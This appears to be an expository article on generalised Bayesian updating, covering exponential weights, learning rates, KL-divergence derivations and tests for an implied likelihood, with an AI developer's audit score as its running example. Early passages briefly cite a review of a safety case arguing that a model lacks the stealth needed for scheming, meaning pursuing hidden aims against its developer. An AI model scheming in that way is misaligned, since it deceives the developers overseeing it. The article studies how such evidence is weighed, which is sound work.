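# Generalised Bayesian updating: replacing the likelihood with a loss, and the role of the learning rate

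## Bayes' rule, losses and the exponential-weights update

Generalised Bayesian updating revises degrees of belief in light of evidence. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the belief in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. The generalised method replaces that probability with a function of a loss, a number that grows as the hypothesis performs worse on the evidence. Another number, the learning rate, determines how far a given loss moves the belief. Statisticians use the method when they have no probability model for their data or do not trust the one they have.

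Suppose, for example, that an AI developer claims its safeguards will hold, and an outside auditor reports that it failed a fifth of the checks. The score is clearly relevant to the claim, but Bayes' rule requires knowing how probable such a score would be if the claim were true and how probable it would be if the claim were false. Nobody knows these probabilities, because no auditor has a record of scores for many similar developers, including some whose claims held and some whose claims did not. The question is whether a person can still revise her belief by a rule written down in advance, or must rely on intuition.

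People who assess safety cases already face this difficulty. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. Its main claim is usually binary, such as that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable risk, and a reader wants to know how confident to be in it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) treated that confidence as a probability and found it hard to quantify. For a fragment of a case with only seven components, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% confidence in the whole fragment.

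*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) assesses evidence without assigning it numbers. Google DeepMind had argued that its models lack the abilities needed for scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims against their developer's wishes. For each claim, the outside reviewers considered whether the evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, and weak confirmation that it lacks such stealth where it would matter in deployment. These grades compare the strength of pieces of evidence. They do not give the probability that a claim is true, and they cannot be multiplied by a prior to calculate it because they have no numerical values.

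### Bayes' rule in odds form

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the axioms of probability. Let H denote the claim under assessment and not-H its denial. The credences in H and not-H sum to 1, so a credence of 0.7 in H leaves 0.3 for not-H. The odds of H are the credence in H divided by the credence in not-H, here 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.333. The credence in H equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is convenient because it turns multiplication into addition.

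The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, not of the hypothesis given the evidence. The term misleads many readers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls it an unfortunate choice. For any one hypothesis, the likelihoods of all possible results sum to one, so a hypothesis that makes one result more probable has to make others less probable.

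With e for the evidence, Bayes' rule in odds form is:

new odds of H = old odds of H × P(e | H) / P(e | not-H)

The ratio on the right is the Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. The encyclopedia entry gives an example from American mortality figures. Let H be the hypothesis that a random American who was alive on 1 January 2000 died during that year. The starting credence is about 0.9%. Learning that the person was 75 or older gives a Bayes factor of about ten, because 57% of those who died that year were in that age group, compared with 5.6% of those who survived. The credence rises to about 8.2%, so H remains improbable despite strong evidence because it was so improbable at the start.

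Some audits do supply the likelihoods. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models the checking of AI-written documents. In its example, a document contains 40 claims, 2 of them false, and a verifier checks 5 claims drawn at random. The document passes if the verifier misses both errors, which has probability (35/40) × (34/39), or 0.763. A document with no false claims always passes. So if these are the only two possibilities, a pass multiplies the odds that the document is sound by 1 / 0.763 = 1.31, and a credence of 0.7 rises to about 0.754. The verifier can calculate these likelihoods because she drew the sample at random.

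Tests of AI models can sometimes be analysed in the same way. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares the probability of a test result under elevated risk with its probability under acceptable risk, for a limited number of roughly independent trials. (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.) The most that a single result can show can then be calculated rather than left to expert judgment.

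An audit of a developer's practices is different. The auditor picks checks because they seem important, so they are not a random sample. Failures tend to cluster, since one careless team can fail ten checks. Worse, not-H covers every way the claim could be false, and the probability of a given score depends on which of them is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* warns more generally that the likelihood of evidence under "none of the hypotheses on the list" almost never has a value that anyone can determine.

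The analyst could guess the likelihood, and a strict subjectivist would tell her to. Subjectivists treat a likelihood as a degree of belief like any other, so if she has opinions about developers and auditors, she can express them as probabilities. The practical objection is that she would have to assign a probability to every score the auditor might have reported, once assuming H and once assuming not-H, when she only wanted to judge how badly one score counts against the claim.

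### From likelihoods to losses

A loss, or penalty, is a number l(h, e) that is larger the worse hypothesis h fits evidence e. It need not be a probability or be derived from one. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, give estimating a median as a simple example. If h is a proposed value for a population's median and e is an observation from that population, the loss can be the distance between h and e. Standard Bayesian updating would require a model of the whole distribution, even if only the median were of interest.

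The exponential-weights update turns losses into new weights. Start with a weight for each hypothesis, the weights summing to one. Then, for every hypothesis h:

new weight of h = old weight of h × exp(−eta × l(h, e)) / total

Here exp is the exponential function, and eta is the learning rate, a positive number that multiplies the loss. The "total" is the sum of the products over all hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the new weights sum to one. A loss of zero gives a multiplier of exp(0) = 1. Larger losses give smaller multipliers, but a finite loss never gives a multiplier of zero, so it can't permanently rule out a hypothesis.

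In this example, three hypotheses have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and losses 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and eta is 1. The multipliers are 0.905, 0.607 and 0.407, and the products are 0.452, 0.182 and 0.081, which sum to 0.716 before rounding. Dividing by that total gives new weights of 0.632, 0.254 and 0.114. The hypothesis with the smallest loss gains weight even though its multiplier is below one, and the other two lose weight. The new weights depend only on the differences between the losses, so adding the same amount to every loss would leave them unchanged.

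With only two hypotheses, H and not-H, one can divide one new weight by the other, and the total cancels:

new odds of H = old odds of H × exp(−eta × D)

where D = l(H, e) − l(not-H, e). D is the penalty difference. A positive D counts against H and a negative D counts in its favour. The factor exp(−eta × D) sits exactly where the Bayes factor sat before. Taking logarithms gives an even simpler form:

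new log-odds of H = old log-odds of H − eta × D

So eta sets how many units the log-odds shift for each unit of difference in penalty. Bissiri and colleagues write the same equation with w instead of eta for the learning rate.

Bayes' rule is a special case. Let the loss be the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, and set eta to 1. Then

exp(−1 × −log P(e | h)) = P(e | h)

and each weight gets multiplied by its likelihood, as Bayes' rule requires. The 40-claim document can serve as a check. A pass has probability 1 if the document is sound, so the log loss of that hypothesis is 0. The log loss of the rival hypothesis is −log 0.763, or 0.271. D is therefore −0.271, and exp(0.271) = 1.31, the Bayes factor from before. With most other losses the result is not Bayes' rule under any likelihood, and the conditions for agreement are strict.

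Using a loss instead of a likelihood gives the analyst more freedom over what counts as evidence. Bissiri and colleagues consider an expert who declares that some unknown quantity is close to zero. No one has a probability model for what experts declare, but it is easy to write down a loss that grows with the square of the quantity's distance from zero, and that is enough to perform the update. An auditor's score is much the same kind of evidence.

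### A safety claim and an audit score

The following example and its numbers are invented. Let H be the claim that, on 31 March 2027, the developer's safeguards will block every attack in a list that an independent laboratory has sealed in advance. The laboratory can settle H by running the attacks on that day. A statement such as "the developer takes safety seriously" would be unsuitable, because people could agree on all the facts and still dispute whether it was true.

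In January 2027 an auditor runs 50 checks on the developer's practices, such as its access controls, incident logs and handling of earlier test results. The audit score s is the share of checks that the developer failed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Next come the losses. A high share of failures should count against H, so let l(H, s) = s. A low share should count against not-H, so let l(not-H, s) = 1 − s. The penalty difference is then

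D = s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

which runs from −1 for a spotless audit to +1 for a complete failure. Suppose that the analyst's credence in H before the audit is 0.7, so that the old odds are 2.333, and that she has settled on eta = 2. Here is the whole calculation for two possible reports, 10 checks failed out of 50 and 40 failed out of 50.

| Step | s = 0.2 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of H: s | 0.2 | 0.8 |
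| Loss of not-H: 1 − s | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Penalty difference D: 2s − 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Exponent: −eta × D | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Factor: exp(−eta × D) | 3.320 | 0.301 |
| New odds: 2.333 × factor | 7.747 | 0.703 |
| New credence: odds / (1 + odds) | 0.886 | 0.413 |

The good report raises the credence from 0.7 to about 0.886, and the bad one lowers it to about 0.413. Both reports move the log-odds by 1.2, in opposite directions. The credence falls further than it rises because it started closer to 1 than to 0.

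The factor of 3.320 comes from two choices, the pair of losses and the value of eta, and a critic can challenge either one. It is not an estimate of how much more probable a score of 0.2 is if the claim is true than if it is false. Many people would want to change the losses above because they are mirror images of each other, which makes 0.5 the neutral score. A developer that fails 40% of its checks therefore still raises the credence slightly, from 0.7 to about 0.777. An analyst who expects any competent developer to pass nearly every check should choose different losses.

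### Origins

The update has appeared in several fields under different names. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, trace exponential weights to work on online prediction by Littlestone and Warmuth, by Vovk, and by Freund and Schapire. In that setting, an algorithm has a set of predictors, observes outcomes one at a time, and shifts weight away from the predictors that have done badly. The weights are a means of predicting well, and using them doesn't require believing that any of the predictors is true.

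In statistical learning, the same formula is called the Gibbs posterior. Zhang studied its properties, and Jiang and Tanner argued that it can outperform an ordinary Bayesian posterior when the probability model is wrong. Catoni and others arrived at it through PAC-Bayes theory, which seeks upper limits on a learner's error on new data. Economists call their version the quasi-posterior. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) treat all of these as members of one family in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*

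Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) made the stronger claim that the formula is itself a valid way to revise a person's beliefs, rather than an approximation to Bayes' rule or a substitute for it. They set out a few conditions that any sensible revision of belief ought to meet, and proved that only the exponential form meets them.

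## Why the update takes an exponential form

Many functions turn a larger loss into a smaller weight. An analyst could divide each weight by one plus the loss, or subtract a multiple of the loss from it, and then rescale the results to sum to one. Bissiri and colleagues give two arguments for the exponential. They prove that it follows from conditions on belief revision, and they argue that it gives the best compromise between fitting the evidence and staying close to the old credences. Both arguments rest on premises that a critic could reject, most easily the premise that losses add up across pieces of evidence.

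### Five conditions and a theorem

Assume that the new weights depend only on the old weights and the losses. Bissiri and colleagues then impose five conditions.

1. Order-independence: updating on one piece of evidence and then on another gives the same weights as updating once on the sum of their losses.
2. Restriction: discarding some hypotheses and then updating gives the same weights as updating and then discarding them.
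3. Monotonicity: if the losses of some hypotheses rise and the other losses stay the same, the hypotheses whose losses rose end up with less weight.
4. Constant loss: if every hypothesis has the same loss, the weights do not change.
5. Shift: adding the same number to every loss makes no difference to the result.

The restriction condition says that the result should not depend on whether a hypothesis is ruled out before or after the update. In the earlier calculation, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 became 0.632, 0.254 and 0.114. If the analyst then learns that the third hypothesis is false, she rescales the other two, and the first gets 0.632 / 0.886 = 0.713. If she had known this before the update, she would have started from 0.625 and 0.375, and the update would again have given the first hypothesis 0.713.

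With three hypotheses, the exponential form is provably the only one that meets all five conditions. A general rule has to work for any number of hypotheses, including three, so it must take the exponential form.

Suppose there are three hypotheses, a, b and c, and that b and c have the same loss. Between b and c alone, the loss is constant, so the update leaves their odds unchanged. The new odds of a against c are therefore the new odds of a against b multiplied by the old odds of b against c. The old odds are related in the same way, so the update multiplies the odds of a against b and of a against c by the same factor. These two comparisons involve the same pair of losses but can start from different odds, so the factor for a given pair of losses can't depend on the old odds.

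By the shift condition, the factor depends only on the difference between the two losses. Call it m(d), where d is the difference. Now let the loss of a exceed the loss of b by d1, and let the loss of b exceed the loss of c by d2. The odds of a against c equal the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c, so

m(d1 + d2) = m(d1) × m(d2)

Monotonicity requires m to decrease as d grows, and the only decreasing functions with this property are m(d) = exp(−w × d), where w is positive.

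This argument does not use order-independence. If restriction means that the loss of a discarded hypothesis no longer matters, which is the natural reading, then order-independence follows from the other four conditions. So someone who doubts that losses add across pieces of evidence can still have reason to use the exponential form for a single piece.

The five conditions do not fix the learning rate w, because every positive value satisfies them. In the audit example, where the old credence is 0.7 and the score is s = 0.2, a learning rate of 0.01 gives a new credence of 0.701, and a learning rate of 100 gives one too close to 1 for an ordinary calculator to tell the difference. Both updates are exponential and order-independent. Bissiri and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst can multiply the loss by an arbitrary factor, and they treat choosing that factor as a separate problem.

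The theorem also needs at least three hypotheses, and the audit example has only two. With two, other rules meet all five conditions. One of them converts a credence into a position on the standard normal curve, subtracts D, and converts the result back. A credence of 0.7 corresponds to position 0.524. A score of 0.2 has D = −0.6, which moves the position to 1.124 and the credence to 0.870, compared with 0.886 under the exponential update. Because the shifts add, the order of the scores doesn't affect the result, so the two-hypothesis case gives no grounds for rejecting this rule.

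The normal-curve rule fails once the analyst divides not-H into parts, such as "exactly one attack gets through" and "several get through". The factor by which it multiplies the odds depends on the old odds, so by the argument above it cannot treat all three pairs of hypotheses consistently. Since not-H covers many ways for the safeguards to fail, she has good reason to want a rule that stays consistent when not-H is divided.

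### The same formula as a compromise

The other derivation treats the choice of new credences as a minimisation problem. Let p be the old distribution of credence over the hypotheses and q a candidate for the new one. If only the evidence mattered, the analyst would choose the q with the lowest expected loss, which means putting all her credence on the hypothesis with the smallest loss. To prevent this, the derivation adds a penalty for moving away from p. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

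KL(q‖p) = sum over h of q(h) × log(q(h) / p(h))

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Because log x is never greater than x − 1, the sum of q(h) × log(p(h) / q(h)) is never greater than the sum of p(h) − q(h), which is zero. Reversing the sign gives the result. The divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) usually differ.

The analyst then chooses q to minimise

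sum over h of q(h) × l(h, e) + (1/eta) × KL(q‖p)

The solution is the exponential-weights update, and the proof takes a few lines. Let Z be the sum over h of p(h) × exp(−eta × l(h, e)), and let q\*(h) = p(h) × exp(−eta × l(h, e)) / Z, which is the updated weight. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

l(h, e) = (1/eta) × [log p(h) − log q\*(h) − log Z]

Substitute this for the loss in the quantity to be minimised. The terms in log p(h) cancel, leaving

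(1/eta) × KL(q‖q\*) − (1/eta) × log Z

Only the first term depends on q. It is never negative and is zero only when q = q\*, so q\* is the unique minimiser.

The audit example illustrates the compromise. With an old credence of 0.7, a score of 0.2 and eta = 2, several candidate credences compare as follows.

| Candidate credence in H | Expected loss | KL divergence | Expected loss + KL / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
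| 0.7 (no change) | 0.380 | 0 | 0.380 |
| 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.026 | 0.333 |
| 0.886 | 0.269 | 0.098 | 0.318 |
| 0.95 | 0.230 | 0.201 | 0.330 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.357 | 0.378 |

Certainty has the lowest expected loss, but it costs so much in divergence that it is barely better than ignoring the audit.

Bissiri and colleagues justify adding the two terms on the grounds that the evidence is independent of the information behind the prior. They take the expected loss from standard decision theory. But a different penalty would change the rule, so the proof would be of little interest if the Kullback–Leibler divergence were chosen only for convenience.

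### Why this divergence

There are many ways to measure how far q has moved from p. One large class uses only the ratio of new weight to old weight for each hypothesis. A member of the class has the form

sum over h of p(h) × g(q(h) / p(h))

where g is a convex function (one whose graph curves upwards) with g(1) = 0. Statisticians call these f-divergences or g-divergences. Choosing g(x) = x log x gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and choosing g(x) = (x − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence.

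Bissiri and Walker (2012) proved in *Converting information into probability measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence* that, up to a positive constant factor, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only member of this class for which updating in stages agrees with updating all at once for every prior and every loss function.

The proof needs only two hypotheses, H and not-H. At the minimum, moving a little more credence from not-H to H must reduce the expected loss by exactly as much as it increases the divergence, and the slope of g determines that increase. When the analyst updates twice, the losses add, while the ratios of new weight to old weight multiply. The slope of g must therefore turn multiplication into addition. A continuous function that does this is a logarithm, apart from a constant, so g has the form x log x.

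With the chi-squared divergence, the final credence depends on the order in which reports arrive and on whether their losses are added before updating. The resulting rule is linear: each hypothesis gains or loses weight in proportion to how far its loss lies from the average loss. Suppose eta is 2, the old credence is 0.7, and two audits give s = 0.2 and s = 0.8. Taking the good report (s = 0.2) first gives a final credence of 0.740, while taking the bad report first gives 0.721. Adding the losses before updating gives 0.7, because the summed losses of H and not-H are equal. The exponential update gives 0.7 in all three cases.

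McAlinn and Takanashi single out the same divergence using a different premise, which they call separability across independent subproblems. Suppose an analyst is assessing two unrelated claims about two different developers. Her starting distribution treats the claims as independent, and the loss for any pair of answers is the sum of their individual losses. Separability requires that the best joint distribution also treat the claims as independent, and that her ranking of such distributions depend only on how she ranks their parts. The exponential update satisfies separability because exp(−eta × (l1 + l2)) is the product of one factor for each claim.

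McAlinn and Takanashi derive from separability that the divergence of a joint distribution must be the sum of the divergences of its parts, and then claim that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only f-divergence that adds up in this way. This claim is slightly too strong, because the reversed divergence, KL(p‖q), is also an f-divergence and also adds up over independent parts. Separability still rules it out, but by an argument that their proof doesn't use: the reversed divergence fails the other half of separability. Minimising it gives each hypothesis a new weight equal to its old weight divided by eta × (loss + constant), and division by a sum of two losses does not split into one factor for each claim.

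Neither result shows that an analyst ought to minimise expected loss plus a penalty. McAlinn and Takanashi explicitly assume this and restrict the penalty to f-divergences, and Bissiri and Walker's theorem starts from the same two premises. A critic can accept order-independence and separability and still ask why the penalty should depend only on ratios of weights.

### A rival that adds instead of multiplying

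The most familiar way to measure distance is to square the differences and sum them. This measure is not an f-divergence, because a move from 0.01 to 0.02 costs the same as a move from 0.50 to 0.51, although the ratios are very different. Suppose the analyst minimises expected loss plus (1/eta) times the sum of squared changes in credence. With two hypotheses, a move from p to q in the credence of H changes the credence of not-H by the same amount in the other direction, so the sum of squares is 2(q − p)². The expected loss is q × D plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

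D + (4/eta) × (q − p) = 0

and therefore

new credence = old credence − (eta/4) × D

This simple rule works well for credences in the middle of the scale. Successive changes add up, so the order of updates doesn't matter. A loss that is equal for both hypotheses leaves their credences unchanged, adding the same amount to both losses doesn't affect the update, and a higher loss for H lowers its credence.

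The rule breaks down at the ends of the scale. In the audit example with eta = 2, a score of 0.2 moves the credence from 0.7 to exactly 1.0, so the analyst becomes certain that the developer's safeguards will block every attack even though the developer failed a fifth of its checks. Any lower score would push the credence above 1, so the rule needs a cut-off, and the result then depends on the order in which reports arrive. For example, an analyst might start at 0.7 and receive one audit with s = 0.1 and another with s = 0.9. If the good report comes first, the credence rises by 0.4, stops at 1, and then falls to 0.6. If the bad report comes first, it falls to 0.3 and then returns to 0.7.

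The rule also violates the restriction condition, even when no credence is near 0 or 1. With more than two hypotheses, it subtracts from each weight eta/2 times the amount by which that hypothesis's loss exceeds the unweighted average of the losses. Take the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 again, with losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and eta = 0.5. The new weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first hypothesis ends up with 0.667 if the analyst discards the third after the update, and 0.675 if the analyst discards it before. The difference is small here, but it means that a hypothesis known to be false can still affect the comparison between two others, depending on when the analyst dropped it.

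The squared-distance rule also violates separability. Suppose two unrelated claims each have a credence of 0.5, are treated as independent, and have a loss of 0.2 if true and 0.8 if false. With eta = 0.5, the rule puts 0.4 on both being true, 0.25 on each mixed case and 0.1 on both being false. The credence in each claim is now 0.65, but the rule has made the claims dependent, although nothing in the prior or the losses connected them. If the analyst then learned that one claim was true, her credence in the other would fall to 0.4 / 0.65, or about 0.615.

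These are serious faults, but additive updating has defenders. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, derived such a rule from the principle that a person should minimise the expected inaccuracy of her beliefs. They measure inaccuracy by the squared distance between her credences and the truth, counting a true hypothesis as 1 and a false one as 0. They consider evidence that fixes new credences for some broad categories but not how credence is distributed inside each one. Richard Jeffrey's rule, the usual answer, multiplies all the credences inside a category by the same factor. Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule instead adds the same amount to each, with a cut-off at zero.

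Their example is a figure seen in the distance. It is Paul, who is male and blond, with credence 1/3; Jeff, who is male and black-haired, with credence 1/2; or Taj, who is female and black-haired, with credence 1/6. A further glimpse leads the observer to set her credence that the person is male at 1/2. Jeffrey's rule gives Paul 1/5 and Jeff 3/10, which preserves the ratio of 2 to 3 between them. The additive rule gives Paul 1/6 and Jeff 1/3, so the ratio becomes 1 to 2. Its expected inaccuracy is lower, though only just: their formula gives 0.778 for the additive rule and 0.780 for Jeffrey's. (The paper prints 35/54, about 0.648, for the additive rule, which appears to be a slip.)

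The exponential update agrees with Jeffrey's. If the glimpse gives Paul and Jeff the same loss, the ratio of their probabilities cannot change, and the right difference in loss between the men and Taj reproduces Jeffrey's numbers exactly. Most people would find this result more natural, since the glimpse revealed nothing about whether the man was Paul or Jeff. Leitgeb and Pettigrew reply that evidence sometimes should change credences within a category, and that keeping the ratio fixed is an extra constraint that their accuracy principle doesn't imply.

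Leitgeb and Pettigrew also accept that their rule, like Jeffrey's, is order-dependent. They argue that setting the same credence from a different starting point reflects a different experience, so there is no reason to expect the same outcome when the order changes. That defence doesn't apply well to audit reports, because their rule's input is the observer's final credence, which depends on where she started, while the audit score is the same number whenever she reads it.

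They count it as an advantage that their rule can raise a credence from zero, which the exponential update cannot do. This matters less than it would if the exponential update had a cut-off, because a finite loss never takes a credence to zero. The restriction condition is still a substantive premise, because someone convinced that squared distance is the right measure of inaccuracy has a principled reason to reject it.

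### When losses should not be added

Adding losses treats each piece of evidence as if the earlier pieces had no bearing on it. Bissiri and Walker explicitly require the pieces of information to be disjoint, meaning that nothing about one could be inferred from another. Audits of the same developer can easily violate this requirement.

Suppose a second auditor runs the same 50 checks as the first, on the same systems, and again finds 10 failures. If the analyst adds the losses, she applies the factor of 3.320 twice, and her credence rises from 0.7 to 0.886 and then to 0.963. But if the second audit was certain to give the same result as the first, it provided no new information, and she should have stayed at 0.886. Order-independence does not prevent this error, because she reaches 0.963 whichever report she reads first.

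When a second report may depend on the first, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the first given H by the probability of the second given H *and the first* to get the probability of both. If the second report merely repeats the first, the second probability is 1 under both hypotheses, so the odds do not change again. Log losses therefore always add, provided that each new one takes the earlier evidence into account. An ordinary loss such as l(H, s) = s depends only on the latest score, so adding up such losses assumes that the scores are independent, which the analyst may never have checked.

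A change in the system causes a different problem. Suppose the January audit gives s = 0.8, the developer then replaces the system's safeguards, and a March audit gives s = 0.2. The two penalty differences cancel, so the credence returns to 0.7. But H concerns the safeguards on 31 March, and the January score describes safeguards that no longer exist. If that score is now irrelevant, the credence should be 0.886, based on the March score alone. If the two scores came in the opposite order, the sum would again give 0.7, but the March score alone would give 0.413.

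Order-independence requires that the result not depend on the order in which the analyst learns things, but it can still depend on the order in which they happened. She can include the date of each audit in the evidence and scale down the losses for older scores, and the update will still be order-independent. But a fixed discount for age is a poor substitute for knowing what changed. A January score may remain fully relevant if the developer only fixed a typing error, and lose all relevance if the developer rebuilt the system. The proper loss for the January report then depends on a later report about the changes, so the total loss is no longer a sum of separate losses for each report.

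McAlinn and Takanashi list a broader set of cases where their separability premise is unreasonable, including dependent time series, network interactions and problems with global constraints. In those cases, they say, coherence no longer singles out the Kullback–Leibler penalty, and other penalties may be appropriate. Repeated audits of one developer are an example of a dependent time series.

The problem is smaller if the analyst accepts the restriction, constant-loss, shift and monotonicity conditions on their own merits. These four conditions still give the exponential form for any single update, and she can treat two overlapping reports as a single piece of evidence. For example, if two audits share some checks, she might pool the checks, counting each once, and calculate one score. She then needs a loss for the combined report, which the five conditions do not determine.

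## When the update is Bayes' rule

The exponential update is Bayes' rule when the loss is log loss and the learning rate is 1. In *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating*, Reid, Frongillo and Williamson (2014) credit Vovk with this observation. With other losses, an update can have the same form without being an instance of Bayes' rule, and it is harder to tell whether it is one. For example, an analyst who scores hypotheses by the share of failed checks has not written down a likelihood, but her losses may still happen to match the negative logarithms of one.

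An implied likelihood is a likelihood under which Bayes' rule would give the same posterior as a given loss and learning rate, for every result that might have occurred. Matching a single result is trivial. In the audit example, a score of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 3.320, and Bayes' rule would do the same if that score had probability 0.332 under H and 0.1 under not-H. Matching every result is harder because the probabilities of all possible scores must sum to one under each hypothesis. Whether an update is Bayesian therefore depends on how the analyst would have updated on the scores she did not see.

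### The theorem and a test

McAlinn and Takanashi state the exact condition in their Theorem 1. Let x stand for a possible result. The exponential-weights update agrees with Bayes' rule under some likelihood if and only if the loss has the form

l(h, x) = −(1/eta) × log P(x | h) + c(x)

where P(x | h) is a likelihood and c(x) depends on the result but not on the hypothesis. In words, the loss must be minus a log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data.

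The proof is short. For any one result, both rules multiply the old weights by a list of numbers, one for each hypothesis, and then rescale. They give the same new weights only if the two lists are proportional, so

P(x | h) = a(x) × exp(−eta × l(h, x))

for some positive number a(x) that is the same for every hypothesis. Taking logarithms gives the theorem, with c(x) = (1/eta) × log a(x). (The paper's supplement has a minus sign in this last equation, a slip that does not affect the result.) In the other direction, a loss of the stated form gives multipliers proportional to the likelihoods, and the constant of proportionality disappears in the rescaling.

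The factor a(x) can be chosen freely because Bayes' rule uses only the ratios between likelihoods. Making a signal rarer by the same factor under every hypothesis leaves the posterior unchanged, a property Noor and Yang (2026) call homogeneity in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*.

Since the probabilities of all results must sum to one, the theorem gives a test. An implied likelihood exists if and only if the analyst can find a positive number a(x) for each result such that

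sum over x of a(x) × exp(−eta × l(h, x)) = 1 for every hypothesis h

This condition does not involve the prior, so if the update is Bayesian for one prior that gives every hypothesis some weight, it is Bayesian for every prior.

### A shortcut that is too strict

McAlinn and Takanashi also give a simpler test, their Corollary 1, which leaves out a(x). According to the corollary, the update is Bayesian if and only if A(h), the sum of exp(−eta × l(h, x)) over all results x, is finite and the same for every hypothesis h.

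Equal sums are sufficient, because the analyst can then divide by the common sum to get a likelihood, but they are not necessary. Suppose there are two possible results, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 under H and 0.9 and 0.1 under not-H. Let eta be 1, and let the loss be the log loss plus a term that depends only on the result, 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

| Hypothesis | exp(−loss), first result | exp(−loss), second result | Sum |
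|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.500 | 0.184 | 0.684 |
| not-H | 0.900 | 0.037 | 0.937 |

The sums differ, so this update fails the diagnostic, but it is still Bayes' rule. It multiplies the odds of H by 0.5 / 0.9 after the first result and by 0.5 / 0.1 after the second, as the original likelihoods require. Setting a(x) to 1 for the first result and to e, about 2.718, for the second restores those likelihoods and brings both sums to one.

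The corollary omits the data-only term a(x) that the theorem allows. An analyst can therefore trust it when the sums agree, but when they differ she still has to look for a suitable a(x).

McAlinn and Takanashi warn against dividing each hypothesis's multipliers by their sum, although this turns any loss with finite sums into a set of probabilities. The divisor usually varies between hypotheses, so Bayes' rule with the new probabilities gives a different posterior from the original update. In the table above, dividing by 0.684 and 0.937 gives H the probabilities 0.731 and 0.269 instead of 0.5 and 0.5.

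Exponential weighting gives the same result as multiplying each old weight by A(h) and then applying Bayes' rule with the normalised probabilities. So if the sums A(h) differ between hypotheses, someone who uses exponential weighting and treats the normalised probabilities as her model has in effect changed her prior before looking at the evidence.

### The sign test for two hypotheses

With only H and not-H, and finitely many possible results, no search for a(x) is necessary. The update multiplies the odds of H by exp(−eta × D), where D is the penalty difference for the result that occurred. An implied likelihood must have this ratio, so

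P(x | H) = P(x | not-H) × exp(−eta × D(x))

The left side must sum to 1 over all results. Summed the same way, the right side is the average of the factors exp(−eta × D), weighted by the probabilities under not-H. So the analyst needs positive probabilities under not-H that sum to 1 and make this average exactly 1.

If some factors are above 1 and others below, she can find weights that make the average equal 1 by shifting weight towards one group or the other. If every factor equals 1, any weights work. But if no factor is above 1 and at least one is below, every weighted average is below 1, and the reverse holds if no factor is below 1 and at least one is above. A factor is above 1 when D is negative and below 1 when D is positive. An implied likelihood therefore exists if and only if D is positive for some results and negative for others, or zero for all of them. The learning rate makes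 no difference, since it cannot change the sign of D.

The audit losses pass this test because D = 2s − 1 is negative for scores below 0.5 and positive for scores above it, and both kinds of score are possible. If the auditor never reported that a developer had failed more than half its checks, no report could lower the credence in H, and the same formula would fail the test.

Other natural losses fail. Suppose the analyst treats the audit only as a search for faults, so that H incurs a loss of s and not-H incurs none. Then D = s, which is never negative. With eta = 2, an audit with no failed checks leaves her credence at 0.7, one failed check in 50 lowers it to 0.692, and ten lower it to 0.610. No result can raise her credence, and if she knows this in advance, 0.7 was already too high. Giving not-H a flat loss of 0.1 fixes this, because D becomes s − 0.1 and an audit with no failed checks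 raises her credence to 0.740.

*Updating Probability* (van Fraassen and Halpern, 2016) describes a doctor who makes the same mistake. The doctor assigns a probability that a patient has a virus and orders a blood test. He says the probability will at least double if the test is positive and stay the same if it is negative. These probabilities cannot all match the proportions of infected people in the population. If people who test positive have the virus at twice the overall rate, those who test negative must have it at less than the overall rate.

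Edwin Jaynes's maximum-entropy rule, or MAXENT, has the same defect. It picks the new distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old one among those that satisfy a given constraint. Suppose that an observer gives credence 0.5 to C and 0.25 each to A and B, and then learns only that A has probability 0.75 if C is false. MAXENT raises her credence in C to 0.533. A figure of 0.25 would have had the same effect, and any figure other than 0.5 raises her credence in C. Van Fraassen and Halpern count this as a violation of their criterion, though they note that the philosopher Jon Williamson has explicitly defended it.

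### The Gaussian-scale example

McAlinn and Takanashi illustrate their theorem with a loss for estimating the spread of data. The data are numbers y, and each hypothesis is a value of sigma, the standard deviation of a normal distribution centred on zero. The loss is y² / (2 × sigma²), summed over the observations. Under the normal model, the negative log-likelihood also contains a log sigma term for each observation. Because the loss omits this term, which depends on the hypothesis, they conclude that the update is not a conditional belief under any probability model.

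The conclusion is correct, but their argument needs another step. The missing term shows that the update does not match the *normal* likelihood, whereas the theorem requires ruling out every likelihood. The reasoning behind the sign test supplies what is missing. Whatever the data, a larger sigma has a smaller loss, except when every observation is exactly zero and the losses are equal. Take one observation and two hypotheses, sigma = 1 and sigma = 2. The penalty difference is y²/2 − y²/8 = 3y²/8, which is never negative. No observation can therefore raise the credence in sigma = 1, and no likelihood behaves like that. (The results now form a continuum, but an average of factors below 1 is still below 1.)

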